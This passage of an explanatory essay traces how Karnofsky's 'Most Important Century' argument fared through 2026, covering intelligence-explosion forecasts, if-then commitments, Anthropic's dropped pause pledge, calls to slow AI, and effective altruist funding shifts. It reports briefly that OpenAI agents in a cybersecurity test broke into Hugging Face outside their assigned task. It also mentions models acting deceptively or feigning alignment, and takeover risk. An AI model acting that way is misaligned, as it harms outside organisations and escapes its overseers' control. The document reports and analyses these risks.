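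Aschenbrenner's focus on automating AI research partly answers the objection Karnofsky had called the weakest point in his series, that a few tasks AI can't do might hold back science as a whole. AI research has fewer such tasks because it needs no clinical trials or mines. But the difficulty returns at a later step, when superintelligent systems would still have to test drugs and build factories. Aschenbrenner's argument works only if they are capable enough to find ways around the delays.

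### Karnofsky at Anthropic

Karnofsky stopped prioritizing his blog and became a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, according to Cold Takes' *About (+highlights)*. He joined Anthropic in 2025. According to the notes for *The most important century (with Holden Karnofsky)*, he works on the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more powerful models. He also helped create RE-Bench, a set of tests that compares AI agents with human experts at AI research.

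Karnofsky has a strong personal interest in the subject. His wife, Daniela Amodei, co-founded Anthropic and is its president, and her brother Dario is its chief executive. In its introduction to *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours says that her position gives him a big financial stake and that nobody could regard him as independent wherever he worked. Anthropic started in 2021, the year the series appeared. He had developed the argument earlier, at Open Philanthropy, but Anthropic benefits when people believe AI is about to become enormously powerful, which is relevant when weighing his later statements.

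In the 2025 interviews, Karnofsky still argues from economic history that today's growth can't last and that either an explosion or a collapse could follow, according to a published summary of *The most important century (with Holden Karnofsky)*. He now watches for the point where AI can do the work of the best human AI research teams, a narrower threshold than PASTA. According to the summary, he guesses that superintelligence would follow in 6 to 12 months.

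Holden Karnofsky is more hopeful than he was in 2021 about people's ability to affect the outcome. He ended his "Most Important Century" series that year with a call to vigilance because he couldn't say which actions would help. By July 2025 he could list 39 projects he wanted people to do, such as training deceptive models to study deception. But he also told 80,000 Hours that he rated humanity's handling of AI "probably pretty close to a 0" on a scale of 0 to 10.

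Even so, he gives roughly even odds that things go well if people remain this reckless. He thinks the first human-level AIs might be somewhat misaligned without all of them seeking power, and that developers could get useful work out of them with fairly simple precautions. A few months of this might amount to millions of person-years of safety research. For example, twelve million copies working at human speed for three months would do three million person-years of work. So the growth in AI labor that makes the transition dangerous could also help people get through it, provided companies use enough of the copies for safety and can check their work.

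Karnofsky's basic picture hasn't changed much. He describes AI as potentially the second advanced species ever, after humans, which is close to the 2021 claim that humans might stop being the main force in world events. The long-run future of the galaxy plays a much smaller part in his later case.

### A century of progress in a decade

William MacAskill, whose paper on the hinge of history is the best-known objection to the series, made a version of the argument himself in 2025. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, he and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI that can do research could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade or less. They ask readers to imagine everything invented between 1925 and 2025 arriving that fast, while people and governments make decisions at their usual speed. The three years between the start of the Manhattan Project and the bombing of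 Hiroshima would take less than four months.

Their calculation compares how fast human and AI research effort grow. The number of human researchers rises by about 4% a year. They estimate that the computation available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the computation needed to run a model falls about tenfold. If those trends continued, AI research effort would grow about 25-fold a year, roughly 600 times the human growth rate. AI's contribution is small at first, but once it matches the human contribution, almost all later growth in research effort comes from AI.

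A rough calculation shows why this could be enough even if ideas keep getting harder to find. If the number of researchers grows 4% a year, it rises about 50-fold in a century. Fitting that century's discoveries into a decade would take ten times as many researchers at the start, and their number would still have to grow 50-fold over the ten years, so research effort would end at about 500 times today's level. Effort that grows 25-fold a year passes that level in two years. If extra researchers duplicated one another's work so much that ten times the output took a hundred times the people, effort would have to reach 5,000 times today's level, which would take three years.

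The calculation covers only thinking, though, and doesn't show that laboratories can run 500 times as many experiments or finish each one sooner. It also assumes the 25-fold trend lasts for two or three years after AI matches human researchers, although the money and electricity for new chips could run short by then.

MacAskill and Moorhouse don't think aligned AI would be enough to make such a decade go well. Besides AI takeover, they list "grand challenges" that people might have to face in quick succession:

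- new weapons, such as engineered pathogens and swarms of tiny drones
- AI that lets a small group seize power without needing soldiers or officials
- ways to make values or rulers permanent
- digital minds that may deserve rights or moral concern
- claims to resources in space
- competition that rewards whoever gives up the most control or caution
- AI that makes it harder, or easier, for people to find out what is true
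- sharing out enormous new wealth
- problems that nobody has thought of yet

Most of these appear in Karnofsky's series, but mainly as consequences of digital people or of settling the galaxy. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat them as problems that governments might face in the same few years, even if no one uploads a mind.

MacAskill can believe this without giving up his earlier doubts, because the claim that a century of change might fit into a decade is weaker than the claim that our time is the most influential in history. In the 2020 chapter he had already called rapid growth the best argument for thinking our time unusually influential, and his work with Moorhouse develops that argument.

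His view of this century seems to have changed a great deal. He later estimated in *Persistent Path-Dependence* that the variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. If so, at most two later centuries could reduce it as much, which would put ours among the three most decisive centuries from now on, even if the future lasts 10 million centuries. Someone who started from the uniform prior in his chapter would need very strong evidence to believe that.

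MacAskill can consistently think that this century will settle a great deal and doubt that it is the best time for altruists to spend their money, because he defines influence as how much good a unit of resources can do at a given time. A century could settle a large part of the future and still give most people little chance to change the result, because they don't understand what is happening or can't reach the few who decide. Nothing in this definition implies that AI is less important than Karnofsky thinks.

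### What company leaders and scientists said in 2026

In January 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that world-transforming AI could be two years away and would soon be "better than humans at essentially everything," according to Semafor. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him as saying that humanity is entering "a rite of passage" that "will test who we are as a species." His view of the transition is close to Karnofsky's, but with a much earlier date.

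In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei says that AI has been improving "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI is getting better at building the next generation of AI. He is also alarmed that in July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. He now wants AI companies to slow down, though when others called for a pause in 2023, he thought it made little sense because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from studying them.

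In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November, Amodei says AI is passing human ability "in domain after domain." He asks for legal speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement," which implies he doesn't think it has happened yet.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed about pacing, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right," but Outlook India notes that neither fully endorsed the plan. It also reports that Anthropic has filed confidential papers toward a possible stock market listing. An executive who warns that his industry's products are dangerously powerful is also telling investors that they are powerful. But a company that only wanted to attract investors would have little reason to ask for legal limits on its own progress.

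Paul Christiano, who influenced the original series, reached similar conclusions in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), the published version of his Hinton Lectures. He expects much faster progress within a year or two as AI begins to automate AI research. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking only for himself.

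The most careful statement of 2026 is *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, whose 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define an intelligence explosion as a speedup that fits years of AI progress into months or less. They expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. They think AI research may well be automated before most other work because it is mostly digital, its results are often easy to measure, and AI companies have unmatched data on how they do this research.

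They estimate that if AI could do expert-level AI research at about today's running costs, the chips one leading company already has could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. The leading companies now employ thousands. At today's rate of efficiency improvement, the automated workforce would then grow 100-fold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

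Software progress can accelerate only if $r$ is above 1. Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of $r$, which range from 1.2 to 1.9. They calculate that if $r$ stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

The result changes a lot depending on where $r$ falls in that range. Suppose software efficiency takes six months to double at first, and each doubling makes further progress twice as hard. Progress then takes about a year to become ten times faster if $r$ is 1.9, and about three and a half years if it is 1.2.

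Chan and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and mixed. They have no direct evidence on how much long training runs would delay progress, and no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate. They agree with Cunningham and colleagues that AI hasn't yet raised research productivity enough for an explosion but is probably getting close. They also accept that even superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

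This last concession separates the intelligence explosion from the productivity explosion in Karnofsky's second premise. He needs both, but Chan's team argues mainly for the first. The claimed speedup has also become smaller as the expected date has come closer:

| Statement | What speeds up | By how much |
|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, 2021 | Science and technology | Many thousands of years of change in a decade or less |
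| MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025 | Science and technology | A century of progress in a decade or less |
| Chan and colleagues, 2026 | AI research | Years of progress in months or less |

The number of people who now take the idea seriously is some evidence for it, but their views aren't all independent. Amodei and Christiano were among the people Karnofsky credited in 2021. Tom Davidson, who wrote Open Philanthropy's report on explosive growth, is one of Chan's co-authors. The views of Hinton, Bengio and Barto are stronger evidence because they made their reputations in AI research and had no part in the original argument.

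Some critics dispute that an acceleration has begun. The economist Noah Smith summarizes the argument in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* The technologist Ramez Naam sees no sign of faster progress yet and says AI still automates only short pieces of research. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that progress has sped up but that each further gain costs more. By contrast, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the company's current acceleration. Outsiders can't check the figure because METR used nonpublic data and Anthropic's own measure of AI ability.

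### AI as a normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offered a rival account in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet, which changed the world greatly, but gradually and under human control. They object to treating AI as a new species, which is how Karnofsky describes it. They expect AI's largest economic and social effects to take decades.

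"AI as Normal Technology" (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, separates inventing an AI method from developing products that use it, and both from the slow process in which people and organizations learn to use the products well. A faster model speeds up only part of this. Factories took about 40 years to get much benefit from electric power, because owners first had to redesign buildings and jobs around it.

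Progress is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a hospital tool for predicting sepsis, which did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases when researchers checked it in practice. An AI can also pass a professional exam without being able to do the job, so rapid gains on tests may be a poor guide to how soon companies can rely on it.

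They think people can stay in charge of very capable systems with methods such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may do, and that more and more jobs will consist of supervising AI. They distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and say people decide how much power to give a system.

Slow diffusion is a strong objection to Karnofsky's claim about the whole economy. Slow diffusion and the low rate of AI use among American firms are weaker objections to the claim about AI research, because AI companies can automate their own research without waiting for anyone else to adopt AI. To rule out an intelligence explosion, Narayanan and Kapoor would have to show that research inside these companies has its own bottlenecks, such as the supply of chips for experiments.

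Later in 2025 they wrote an article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with Daniel Kokotajlo and other forecasters behind *AI 2027*. The two groups agreed that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning roughly AI that can match people in all areas. They also agreed that strong AGI wouldn't be normal if companies developed and deployed it in the near future. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether such AI is coming soon. Both groups thought that a secret intelligence explosion inside a company would be bad and that governments should watch for one.

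Kapoor and Narayanan have since worked on measuring how reliable AI agents are. Chan and colleagues cite the pair's February 2026 paper as evidence that today's systems still have many weaknesses. Unreliable agents are harder to use in business, which slows diffusion, but unreliability doesn't always make them safer. OpenAI ran about 1,200 agents in the July test, and those that attacked Hugging Face were acting outside their assigned task, so the attack didn't depend on customers adopting them first.

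## What believers say should be done

Someone can accept the whole argument and still have no idea what to do about it. Large stakes make an action worthwhile only if it changes the outcome and the person can tell whether the change is for the better. Suppose an action has a chance $p$ of raising the odds of a good future by $d$, and otherwise lowers them by the same amount. If a good future is worth $V$, the expected value of the action is

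$$(2p-1)\,d\,V$$

This is zero if $p$ is 50%, however large $V$ is, or if $d$ is zero, for example because a few people in one company decide everything. If $p$ is 55%, it is a tenth of what it would be if the person were certain.

Karnofsky worries mostly about $p$. His Cold Takes post *How to make the best of the most important century?* describes two ways of looking at the problem that often lead to opposite recommendations.

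### Caution and competition

The "caution" frame is about how the transition to a world with transformative AI happens. Karnofsky ranks four kinds of transition from worst to best:

1. Misaligned AI takes over and spreads through space in pursuit of its own objectives.
2. Countries or coalitions that already have copyable minds race to expand, and perhaps go to war. He calls this "adversarial technological maturity," and thinks one regime could end up permanently in charge of much of the galaxy.
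3. Countries negotiate in advance. Each might get a region of space and a limit on how many digital people it may create.
4. The world coordinates well enough to put off every irreversible step while people decide together what they want. Toby Ord calls this the Long Reflection.

The order isn't strict. A war won by people who enjoy inflicting suffering could be worse than misaligned AI.

People who think this way want more time, so they might try to build trust between the major powers, discourage governments and investors from investing heavily in AI, and ask AI companies to think harder before publishing their research.

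The "competition" frame is about who develops PASTA first. If one country develops it before the others, its government could decide how to regulate an explosion of new technology. People who think this way might try to speed up AI in less authoritarian countries, or at companies whose leaders they trust.

A grant that helps an American company build better models would look like progress to people who care most about competition between countries, and like lost time to prepare to people who care most about caution. The two groups can also favor the same action. Someone who cares most about caution may want a careful country to hurry now, so that it gains a large enough lead to slow down later.

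Karnofsky takes both seriously, but he expects people to overrate competition because they find it easier to root for the good guys than to fear a disaster nobody intends, and because they are too sure who the good guys are. Speeding up a favorite company is also exciting and lucrative.

Much of the choice depends on how hard it is to align AI with human intentions. Karnofsky cites an informal survey that asked about 117 people working on long-term AI risk how likely alignment failures were to ruin much of the future's value. Their answers ranged from below 5% to above 95%, so an outsider can't settle the question by deferring to them.

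### Actions that might help either way

Karnofsky lists a few actions that he thinks are valuable whichever frame is right:

- technical research on alignment
- research on strategic questions, such as how quickly AI will improve
- helping governments and societies to have better and more inclusive values
- spreading the ideas and building communities of people who take them seriously

He also suggests donating, but with little enthusiasm. He says that sending $1 trillion to the right place wouldn't solve the problem, because too few people understand it well enough to spend the money.

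Some of these actions are less robust than Karnofsky suggests. One of his examples of alignment research is using human feedback to train AI to summarize text. OpenAI later used the same general technique to turn a language model into ChatGPT, which set off much of the race that advocates of the caution frame warn against. Spreading the ideas can also backfire. In 2023 he worried that people would hear only that AI is powerful and scary, and conclude that people like them should build it.

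Karnofsky ends his series with *Call to Vigilance*, in which he describes feeling "an odd mix of intensity, urgency, confusion and hesitance." Because so much is uncertain, he asks readers to take the robustly good actions available rather than rush to do something and then move on. He also asks them to put themselves in a better position to act later by learning about AI and policy, meeting others who are interested, and moving toward relevant work when they can.

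Karnofsky doesn't think people should wait for experts to agree. In the collected Cold Takes series, he compares the situation to the COVID-19 pandemic, when the evidence pointed to something big before institutions were ready to respond. Anyone who ignored every idea without a robust consensus would never be early to an important problem, and he accepts some risk of self-delusion to avoid that. Vigilance limits the harm of being wrong, since a person who studied AI needlessly has lost much less than a government that needlessly reorganized its economy.

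### How the advice became specific

In *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* (February 2022), Karnofsky treated the lack of answers to them as the main obstacle. He estimated that fewer than 20 people across all organizations worked full-time on such questions. He thought a talented newcomer could become one of the 25 most broadly knowledgeable people on alignment within a year.

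Answers to the questions on the list could change how funders spend their money. If someone could show that alignment is very hard, funders could spend large sums on persuading countries to cooperate, or equally large sums on speeding up the countries and companies most likely to use AI wisely if it turned out to be easy. Other questions include what result would deserve a $1 billion prize, how to value a world run by misaligned AI against a mediocre human one, and what a company should do if it is about to develop transformative AI.

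A year later, Karnofsky wrote advice for particular groups. His Cold Takes post *What AI companies can do today to help* recommends alignment research, strong security against theft, and less hype. It also recommends that companies prepare to act against their financial interest by choosing investors and employees who would accept this, and by deciding in advance when they would stop training more powerful models. But a careful company also has to be successful enough to matter, so it has to keep balancing caution against progress. Karnofsky's wife had equity in both OpenAI and Anthropic, which gave his household a financial stake in this idea.

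Holden Karnofsky mostly advised governments to hold off. In the Cold Takes post *How major governments can help with the most important century*, he argued that governments find it harder than companies to abandon rules that no longer make sense, and that governments lean too far toward competition. He wanted them to hire people who understand the risks, fund alignment research, monitor other countries' AI capabilities, and keep their options open. He also thought AI companies generally shouldn't try to get governments to pay more attention to AI.

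*What AI companies can do today to help* is wary of companies raising awareness of AI with governments. A reader of the LessWrong copy agreed with almost everything else in it, and seems to have been right to disagree on this point. By late 2026 Dario Amodei was asking for legal limits on the speed of AI progress, and governments can't write or enforce such limits well unless they have already followed AI for years.

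Cold Takes' *Jobs that can help with the most important century* suggests that individuals work in areas such as safety research, information security and government. It warns against a "time to be a hero" attitude and says that someone will almost certainly think any given job in the field is useless or harmful.

### If-then commitments

Karnofsky's most concrete proposal, the if-then commitment, is meant to avoid the argument over how dangerous AI is. A developer commits that if an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and that it will delay deployment if necessary. Karnofsky described the idea in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*. He had left Open Philanthropy that April to study which AI capabilities could cause a global catastrophe, how to detect them early, and how to handle them safely (Karnofsky,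 *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, 2024).

A company might promise that if a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, it won't release the model until safeguards reliably block such requests. The promise would restrict the company only once a model had this ability, so people who expect that soon and people who doubt it will ever happen could both agree to it. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others recommended such commitments in the journal *Science*, according to *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem*, which proposes making them binding through a treaty.

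The idea works only if tests detect the capability in time, the mitigation exists, and the company keeps its word when that becomes expensive. One reader of the treaty proposal asked whether the plan was to race to the brink and hope to be able to stop there.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* raises the related problem that people get used to warning signs. It describes a hypothetical commitment, written in 2020, to pause AI development if models behaved deceptively or pretended to be aligned. It argues that companies should pause because models have now done such things or come close. Anyone choosing the conditions in hindsight can pick ones that models have already met, so the example doesn't show that the danger is here. But companies that write their own conditions can also change them after seeing what models do.

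### Anthropic drops its pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the best-known attempt to put the idea into practice. In February 2026 the company rewrote it and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

Believers who oppose a pause by a single company argue that if one company stops and the others don't, less careful developers will build the same AI. Karnofsky said in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that the race to build AGI "isn't a coordination failure." If competitors want to race whatever Anthropic does, Anthropic would lose influence by pausing alone, and the world would gain little time.

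But a rule that requires a pause only from a company with a lead has the least effect in a close race, when pressure to cut corners is greatest. If three companies are evenly matched and all follow the rule, none of them ever has to pause, however dangerous their models become. The publication Transformer headlined its article on the change "The end of voluntary pauses."

Karnofsky wrote in 2023 that such commitments should generally be non-binding, because nobody can predict the future well enough to write good binding ones. He hoped a promise would still make a company more likely to do the right thing. He also hoped competitors and regulators would adopt the best promises and treaties would eventually include them, but Anthropic gave up its promise before that happened.

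Some companies still paused training voluntarily. In August, Anthropic said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, and OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its own. Both pauses followed incidents in which AI agents had broken into other organizations' systems. The companies were reacting to the kind of harm that if-then commitments are supposed to prevent.

### The calls to slow down

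In September 2026 Amodei proposed three steps for slowing AI progress: independent evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Governments have been less willing to limit the speed of AI development. According to Axios, President Trump said the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He then signed an accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord has no legal force, and the Associated Press described it as self-policing. The United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, but neither this agreement nor the accord limits speed.

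The case for slowing down requires that transformative AI is near, that there is a real chance of losing control of it, and that the extra time could be put to use, for example on safety research that couldn't happen later. These premises come from Karnofsky's more modest claim and the caution frame, and they don't depend on a future galactic civilization. Someone who cares mainly about competition could support a slowdown only if rivals slowed too, so Amodei's other two steps matter more to them than the evaluators do.

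A rough calculation shows how much the two versions of Karnofsky's claim differ. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would end all deaths as soon as it arrived, which is a generous assumption, about 300 million people, or nearly 4% of everyone alive, would die because of a five-year delay. If only people alive now count, the delay would be justified if it cut the chance that AI kills everyone by about four percentage points, or less if AI's medical benefits arrived gradually. If civilization could last a billion years and future people count too, a reduction of about one in 200 million would be enough, and a one-in-a-million reduction would justify a delay of nearly 1,000 years. That result is a reason to distrust the billion-year calculation as a guide to policy.

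In 2023, Karnofsky considered another objection to delay. The later transformative AI arrives, the more computers there will be to run copies of it, so the change could be more sudden. He still preferred delay because he saw at least a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive within ten years, when safety work would still be at an early stage.

### Spending now or later

Altruists also have to decide whether to spend their money now or invest it. The choice depends on whether this is the most influential time in MacAskill's sense. If money grows by 5% a year after inflation, $1 becomes about $1.63 in ten years. If a dollar does the same good whenever it is spent before transformative AI arrives, and none afterwards, waiting ten years is better unless the chance of its arriving in that time is above 39%. Under these assumptions, someone with Karnofsky's 2021 forecast would have waited,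 but someone who expects transformative AI by 2030 would spend now.

The assumption that money does equal good now or later could be wrong in either direction. Donors may know more later about what helps, as Karnofsky did by 2025, but early research can guide the work that follows.

His 2022 list suggests a third option, which is to buy shares in companies that would do especially well if transformative AI came sooner than expected. A fund that did this would have the most money when the need was most urgent. He estimated that one extra percentage point of return per year could be worth over $1 billion to large funders over a decade. The drawback is that the fund would profit from the AI race it might want to slow down.

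Karnofsky and MacAskill disagreed less about what to do than their claims suggest. Much of what Karnofsky recommended in 2021, including learning, building communities and getting into position, resembles what MacAskill counts as investment. A person could do all of this without believing this is the most important century, as long as important decisions might come within their career.

### Neglecting people alive today

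In October 2021, the philosopher Peter Singer answered Karnofsky's essay on the strangeness of our era in a Project Syndicate column that Common Dreams (2021) reprinted. Singer grants that people now alive may be making choices that determine whether billions of stars are populated, but he worries about what people might do if they believe it. Citing Phil Torres, a critic of longtermism, he argues that any present problem short of extinction can seem almost insignificant compared with such a future, while almost any action that improves the odds of survival can seem justified. He recalls that Lenin and Stalin justified their crimes with the promise of communism, and the Nazis theirs with the promise of a "Thousand-Year Reich." He doesn't accuse anyone in the debate of wanting atrocities, but notes that Marx didn't want them either.

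Singer recommends reducing the risk of extinction in ways that also help people now and in the near future. He thinks that if we are at the hinge of history, fighting poverty and improving education are as likely to help as almost anything else, and that if we aren't, they will still have done good.

The second half of that argument is sound, but the first half is hard to believe about AI. Better schools in poor countries might make the world wiser over several generations, but they would do little to make an AI system safer in the next ten years. If transformative AI is that close, most of the people it endangers are already alive, and the case for protecting them doesn't depend on valuing the distant future. Singer's objection has more force if the danger is a century away, or if someone uses a tiny chance of affecting trillions of lives to justify neglecting the poor. In either case, money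 and talent are limited, and what goes to AI can't also go to problems such as malaria.

His historical comparison also fits part of Karnofsky's own account. Karnofsky warns that if countries suspect one another of planning to lock in their rule, they might attack early to prevent it. They could start such a war even if they were wrong about lock-in, because they would only have to believe that whoever wins this century wins permanently.

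## Influence on effective altruist priorities

In 2021 effective altruists, who use evidence and argument to decide how to do the most good with their money and careers, still rated global health highest among their causes. AI and other long-run risks were catching up, and animal welfare ranked below both.

Karnofsky wanted to reach effective altruists as well as the general public. In *Holden Karnofsky on the most important century*, he says that hardly anyone saw the world the way his colleagues did, and that this was holding their work back. He calls his blog's subject "avant-garde effective altruism" and compares it to jazz. A person who likes Louis Armstrong may hear a devotee's favorite record as noise, and a person who likes the idea of $5 bed nets may react the same way to digital people. Karnofsky started by caring about people with malaria, then animals in factory farms, then people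 who don't exist yet, and he thinks each step follows from the last.

### How the essays spread

Karnofsky posted the essays on his blog, Cold Takes, and copied them to the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, where readers argued with him in the comments. The blog also offers the series as audio, a PDF and a Kindle book. 80,000 Hours interviewed him about it at length, and an animated video followed.

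One commenter on *The Most Important Century the Animation* wrote that without the video they would have read the series months later or not at all. They had put it off because they expected it to be unconvincing, and they found the video unconvincing too. They asked what anyone should do differently if this were only the 17th most important century.

By 2023 people were recommending the series to newcomers curious about AI safety. The researcher who harshly criticized it that year complained about this, and a commenter agreed that it was becoming a foundational introduction for people who want to reduce existential risk. There don't seem to be any public readership figures, and page views wouldn't show how many readers changed their minds.

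### Where the money went

Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), it began funding AI safety in 2015, six years before the series. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to Stanford students who wanted to run a summer program for software engineers. The program, now called MATS, had five fellows in its first cohort and now trains several cohorts of around 100 people a year.

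Reliable yearly funding totals for AI and global health since 2019 are hard to compile. The best attempts come from forum users who add up published grants. The earlier of two posts called *Historical EA funding data* put global health funding in 2021 at about $400 million across the movement's main funders. Its author found this surprisingly low, because GiveWell alone had just reported directing more than $500 million.

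The later post, *Historical EA funding data* (2025), initially reported that effective altruist funding had fallen steadily since 2022. One commenter calculated that, after inflation, funding fell between 2022 and 2024 by 9% for global health, 13% for long-run risks and 23% for animal welfare. The author then added missing funders and Open Philanthropy grants that weren't in its public database, and withdrew the conclusion that funding was declining. The corrected figures for 2024 and 2025 aren't comparable with those for earlier years. The author also did a quick breakdown of Open Philanthropy's spending on long-run risks, which showed that spending on AI had grown while spending on the other areas had stayed about the same for five years.

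Longterm Wiki, a site that uses an AI model to check its entries, cites a LessWrong analysis that gives a rough total of $336 million for AI safety out of $2.8 billion from 2017 to 2024.

| Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving | Period | Amount | Share of its giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 2017–2024 | $336 million | 12% |
| Technical AI safety only | 2024 | $46 million | about 7% |
| Technical AI safety only | 2025 | $157 million | about 15% |
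| Global health, wellbeing and farm animals | 2025 | over $400 million | about 40% |

The shares for single years are rough calculations. Coefficient Giving directed just over $1 billion in 2025 and says this was more than 50% above the year before, so it directed about two-thirds of a billion in 2024. The technical figures exclude AI policy grants, so AI as a whole received more than 15% in 2025. The last row comes from Coefficient Giving's *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026).

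The argument of the series does not seem to have caused a surge of money for AI safety soon after 2021. Open Philanthropy spent $336 million over eight years, an average of $42 million a year, and three years after the series it was still spending only $46 million on technical work. The big increase came in 2025. Coefficient Giving says more capable AI had made safety experiments more practical, so the field was now short of money and people rather than useful ideas.

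Global health did not lose funding in the end. In December 2025 Coefficient Giving promised $175 million for 2026 to programs that GiveWell recommends, and it later raised this to $1 billion, more than six times what it spent on technical AI safety in 2025. It calls the increase a one-off, made partly because it expects much more philanthropic money for global health in future. GiveWell made $418 million of grants in 2025 and expects to approach or pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026).

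AI has started to affect the global health budget in another way. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a $10–30 million call from Coefficient Giving for research, policy and similar work on how AI's advances could help or harm people in poorer countries. The call is for people who take seriously that AI might transform the world, and it does not cover new AI health tools.

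Smaller donors still favor global health. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (2026) estimates that groups raising money for effective charities sent about 50% of the money they raised to global health and about 30% to reducing global catastrophic risks. The number of donors grew from about 69,000 in 2024 to 86,000 in 2025.

### Career advice and community surveys

80,000 Hours made the clearest change of direction. Niel Bowerman and the organization announced it on the forum on March 20, 2025, in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025). The organization would focus on helping people work on a safe transition to a world with AGI, and do little or no research on careers unrelated to AI. It kept its old articles online and continued to list some other jobs, but set a higher bar for them.

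80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* explains that AGI by 2030 had become plausible, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years earlier, and that there was a chance to influence AGI before laws and norms were settled. The article doesn't mention Karnofsky's essays. 80,000 Hours had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, so in 2025 it was acting more single-mindedly on a view it already held. It admitted that this was a bet that might fail. Some forum readers objected that it hadn't consulted the community, and one worried that it could lose credibility for years if AI progress stalled.

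Surveys show that the movement's opinions had also begun to shift in a similar way before the series. In Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization*, 42% of respondents said they had changed their main cause since joining. Of those, 57% had moved away from global poverty, and 54%, or nearly a quarter of all respondents, had moved toward the long-term future and catastrophic risks.

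Elsey and Moss report in *EA Survey* that support for work on AI risk rose steadily between 2019 and 2022, when AI risk and global poverty were the two highest-rated causes. Pedersen and Moss report in the next survey, *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, that the two tied for the top. AI was a top priority for 35% of respondents and global health for 30%. Animal welfare, which had also risen since 2015, reached the leading group for the first time.

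In a smaller survey around the end of 2023, respondents said they would give an average of 29.7% of the movement's money to global health, 23.2% to AI and 18.7% to farm animals. Many people imagine a less even split between AI and global health when they hear that the movement has "gone all in" on AI.

The people who answer the survey change from year to year, so average support for a cause can rise because supporters joined or opponents left, even if nobody changed their mind.

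### Whether the essays changed minds

Nearly all the developments that might be credited to the series could have happened without it. Karnofsky was already directing Open Philanthropy's grants on AI before he publicly explained his reasons, and its staff had published their reports separately, so readers persuaded by Cotra's forecast might have come across it anyway.

The community surveys can't separate the effect of the essays from anything else that happened between 2020 and late 2022. The last survey before the series was in 2020, and the first one after it ran in November and December 2022, when two other major events were in the news. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that November. Its founder had been one of the movement's biggest donors, and its charitable fund had mostly supported long-run causes. At the end of the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, and millions of people saw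 what language models could do.

Rethink Priorities, which runs the survey, says in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* that the shifts in priorities since 2015 probably reflect events that affected particular causes, such as COVID-19, along with wars and changes in funding. It doesn't attribute the shifts to any piece of writing.

The survey questions closest to the series are about the far future and digital minds. In 2022, 46% of respondents agreed that our effect on the very long-term future is the most important consideration in doing good, and 37% disagreed. Only 27% agreed that most of the future's expected value lies in the experiences of digital minds or other nonbiological beings, while 43% disagreed. By 2024, agreement with the statement about the long-term future had fallen by about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, and agreement with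 the one about digital minds had risen by about as much. Support for work on AI rose over the same period. I think this suggests that people moved toward AI because they expected it soon, and not because Karnofsky's arguments about the far future had persuaded them. Longtermism was already popular before the series. In the 2020 survey, the last before it appeared, 68.5% of respondents agreed with a statement of longtermism and 17.7% disagreed. The lower figure for 2022 is not evidence that the series made longtermism more popular, though the two surveys may have worded the statement differently. The survey first asked about digital minds in 2022, so the series could already have changed opinions on that subject by then.

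Alexander Berger, now Coefficient Giving's chief executive, heard the argument for years while he worked on global health there and Karnofsky worked on AI. He writes that he was at first skeptical that AI risk was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. Watching AI improve changed his mind. Each year he half expected progress to slow, but it didn't. He now thinks that people who expected AGI soon have predicted events much better than he has. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, also describes Berger's early doubts.

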